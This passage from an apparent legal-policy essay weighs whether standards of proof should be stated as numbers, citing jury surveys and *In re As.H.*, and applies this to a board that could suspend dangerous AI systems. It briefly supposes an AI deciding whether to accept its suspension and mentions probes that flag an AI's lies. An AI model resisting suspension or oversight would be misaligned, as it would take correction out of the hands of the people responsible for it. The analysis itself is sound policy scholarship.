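One experiment is closer to *Addington* than a patent case is, because it also involved a finding about a person's condition. In a thesis, *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 undergraduates read a transcript and decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability. Some applied preponderance and others clear and convincing evidence, with or without a number attached to the standard. Both the standard and the presence of a number significantly affected their decisions. This result supports the view that the choice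 of standard matters for diagnoses too, although students reading a transcript is very different from a commitment hearing.

### The case for and against stating a number

If numbers influence jurors more reliably than words, a law on AI could state its standard of proof as a number. Harry Saunders has argued that American courts should do this for the criminal standard, because two juries can reach different verdicts on the same facts by interpreting the standard differently. He surveyed 130 business professionals, and the figures they gave for reasonable doubt ranged from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

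Climate scientists have tried a partial solution, defining their words in a separate guide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent, but members of the public in one survey took the phrase to mean between 65 and 75 per cent. Respondents understood best when they saw the words and the number together.

If the law gave the standard of proof as a number, people could see how much worse lawmakers considered a wrongful suspension than a wrongful release, and could argue with them about it.

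In Simon and Mahan's survey, over 90 per cent of judges opposed letting jurors estimate a probability and having the court derive the verdict from it. Judge Richard Posner saw a large difference between telling jurors to set aside unreasonable doubts and asking them whether the probability of guilt exceeded 75, 95 or 99 per cent. The law professor Kevin Clermont argues that people judge uncertainty on a coarse scale, so lawmakers should not create finer distinctions than jurors can use. Under a 75 per cent threshold, a board that can't tell 74 per cent from 76 would still have to decide cases as if it could.

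Estimating the probability of guilt before voting may also change the verdict. Among Simon and Mahan's jurors, 51 per cent voted guilty when they gave a verdict straight away, but only 38 per cent did when they estimated the probability first. Students also voted guilty less often when they estimated first. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the gap, but if the effect is real, a board that had to write down a probability might suspend fewer AIs under the same standard.

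Numbers are also easy to misuse. In *In re As.H.* (2004), a robbery case in Washington, D.C., the only evidence against a boy came from a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeals court overturned the finding of guilt, two to one, citing Simon and Mahan's survey to claim that very few judges, if any, would accept 80 per cent as proof beyond reasonable doubt. That was wrong: 108 of the 347 judges who answered the question would have convicted at 80 per cent or less. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

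The court also compared the witness's confidence with the standard of proof, although an eyewitness who is 80 per cent sure can be much less likely than that to be right. An AI tribunal would be strongly tempted to make the same mistake, since its evidence would include figures. When lies are rare, most of the denials a probe flags may be honest, even if it catches 94 per cent of lies and so seems to pass a 75 per cent threshold easily.

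Experts can also create false precision. Seltzer and colleagues recall the physicist Richard Feynman's criticism of NASA after the *Challenger* disaster. He said the agency had turned engineers' subjective judgements about risk into numbers while ignoring historical data, which produced absurdly low estimates. A board's estimate for an AI would have a similar weakness because it would start from a guessed base rate.

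An approximate number would be a reasonable compromise. The law could define clear and convincing evidence as evidence that makes a claim highly probable, "roughly three chances in four or better", and specify that no single test result can be compared directly with that figure. The board could then explain in words why the evidence was strong enough, without giving a precise probability, such as 78 per cent, that the AI was dangerous. This would probably bring board members' thresholds for proof closer together, though it would not make their estimates of the danger more accurate.

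### Whether an expert board would do better

Unlike a jury, the panel of humans and AI persons that Alexander and Simon propose would hear case after case. Experience with a standard seems to help. Judges apply preponderance of the evidence constantly, and their answers about it in the most recent survey varied little. But they agreed less about clear and convincing evidence, and those who had served for more than ten years gave much the same answers as newer judges.

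Some researchers think that doctors and engineers interpret words such as "likely" more consistently than the public does. But a technical board might still misapply the standard, even if it understood the evidence much better than a jury would. Scientists commonly call a result significant if it would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A board member might take such a result to mean that an AI is 95 per cent likely to be dangerous, which ignores the base rate.

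Unlike a jury, a permanent board could be tested before it decided any real cases. Officials could give the same file to several panels, tell some to require a preponderance of the evidence and others clear and convincing evidence, and compare how often each group chose suspension. If the results did not differ, lawmakers could rewrite the instruction and test it again.

It is hard to tell from real verdicts whether the wording matters, because a change in the standard also changes which cases reach court. Schwartz and Seaman discuss a study that compared patent trials from 1966 to 1982, when, by the study's account, courts applied the lower standard to new evidence, with trials from 2008 to 2010 under the higher one. Challengers won 32 per cent of the time in the first period and 34 per cent in the second. But patent litigation had changed greatly by then. Juries decided many cases that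 judges would once have heard, and the parties may have settled different cases. If an authority expected to lose weak cases under a high standard and stopped bringing them, the standard would protect harmless AIs even if the board's rate of suspension stayed the same.

### The standard as a statement about liberty

Burger also thought that the choice of standard matters because it reflects the value that society places on individual liberty. He quoted an earlier opinion that adopting a standard is "more than an empty semantic exercise", and added that standards matter for their symbolic meaning as well as their practical effect.

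The symbolic reason alone can't support the ruling. Burger's main objection to preponderance was that it risks more wrongful commitments, which assumes that the wording changes verdicts. If it doesn't, a patient gains little from the more respectful phrase, and the public may feel reassured by a protection that does nothing. The experiments make this worry less serious because they suggest the wording changes at least some decisions. As a symbol, the wording might also lead hospital staff or judges to take a patient's liberty more seriously, but none of these studies measured that.

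If the wording of the standard didn't change decisions, it would probably matter less to an AI deciding whether to accept a suspension than to people. The argument that fair hearings encourage cooperation depends on the AI's actual chance of losing, and a capable system could study the board's record instead of trusting the statute's language. But a legislature that required clear and convincing evidence to confine a patient and only a preponderance to suspend an AI would seem to be telling people that the AI's liberty is worth less.

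Some lawmakers would choose a lower standard of proof because they valued the AI's liberty less than a human's, particularly if they doubted that the AI was really a person. Others might value its liberty just as highly but choose the lower standard because they feared a much greater harm. The public couldn't tell from the standard alone which reason lawmakers had, so a legislature that wanted to send a clear message would have to explain its choice.
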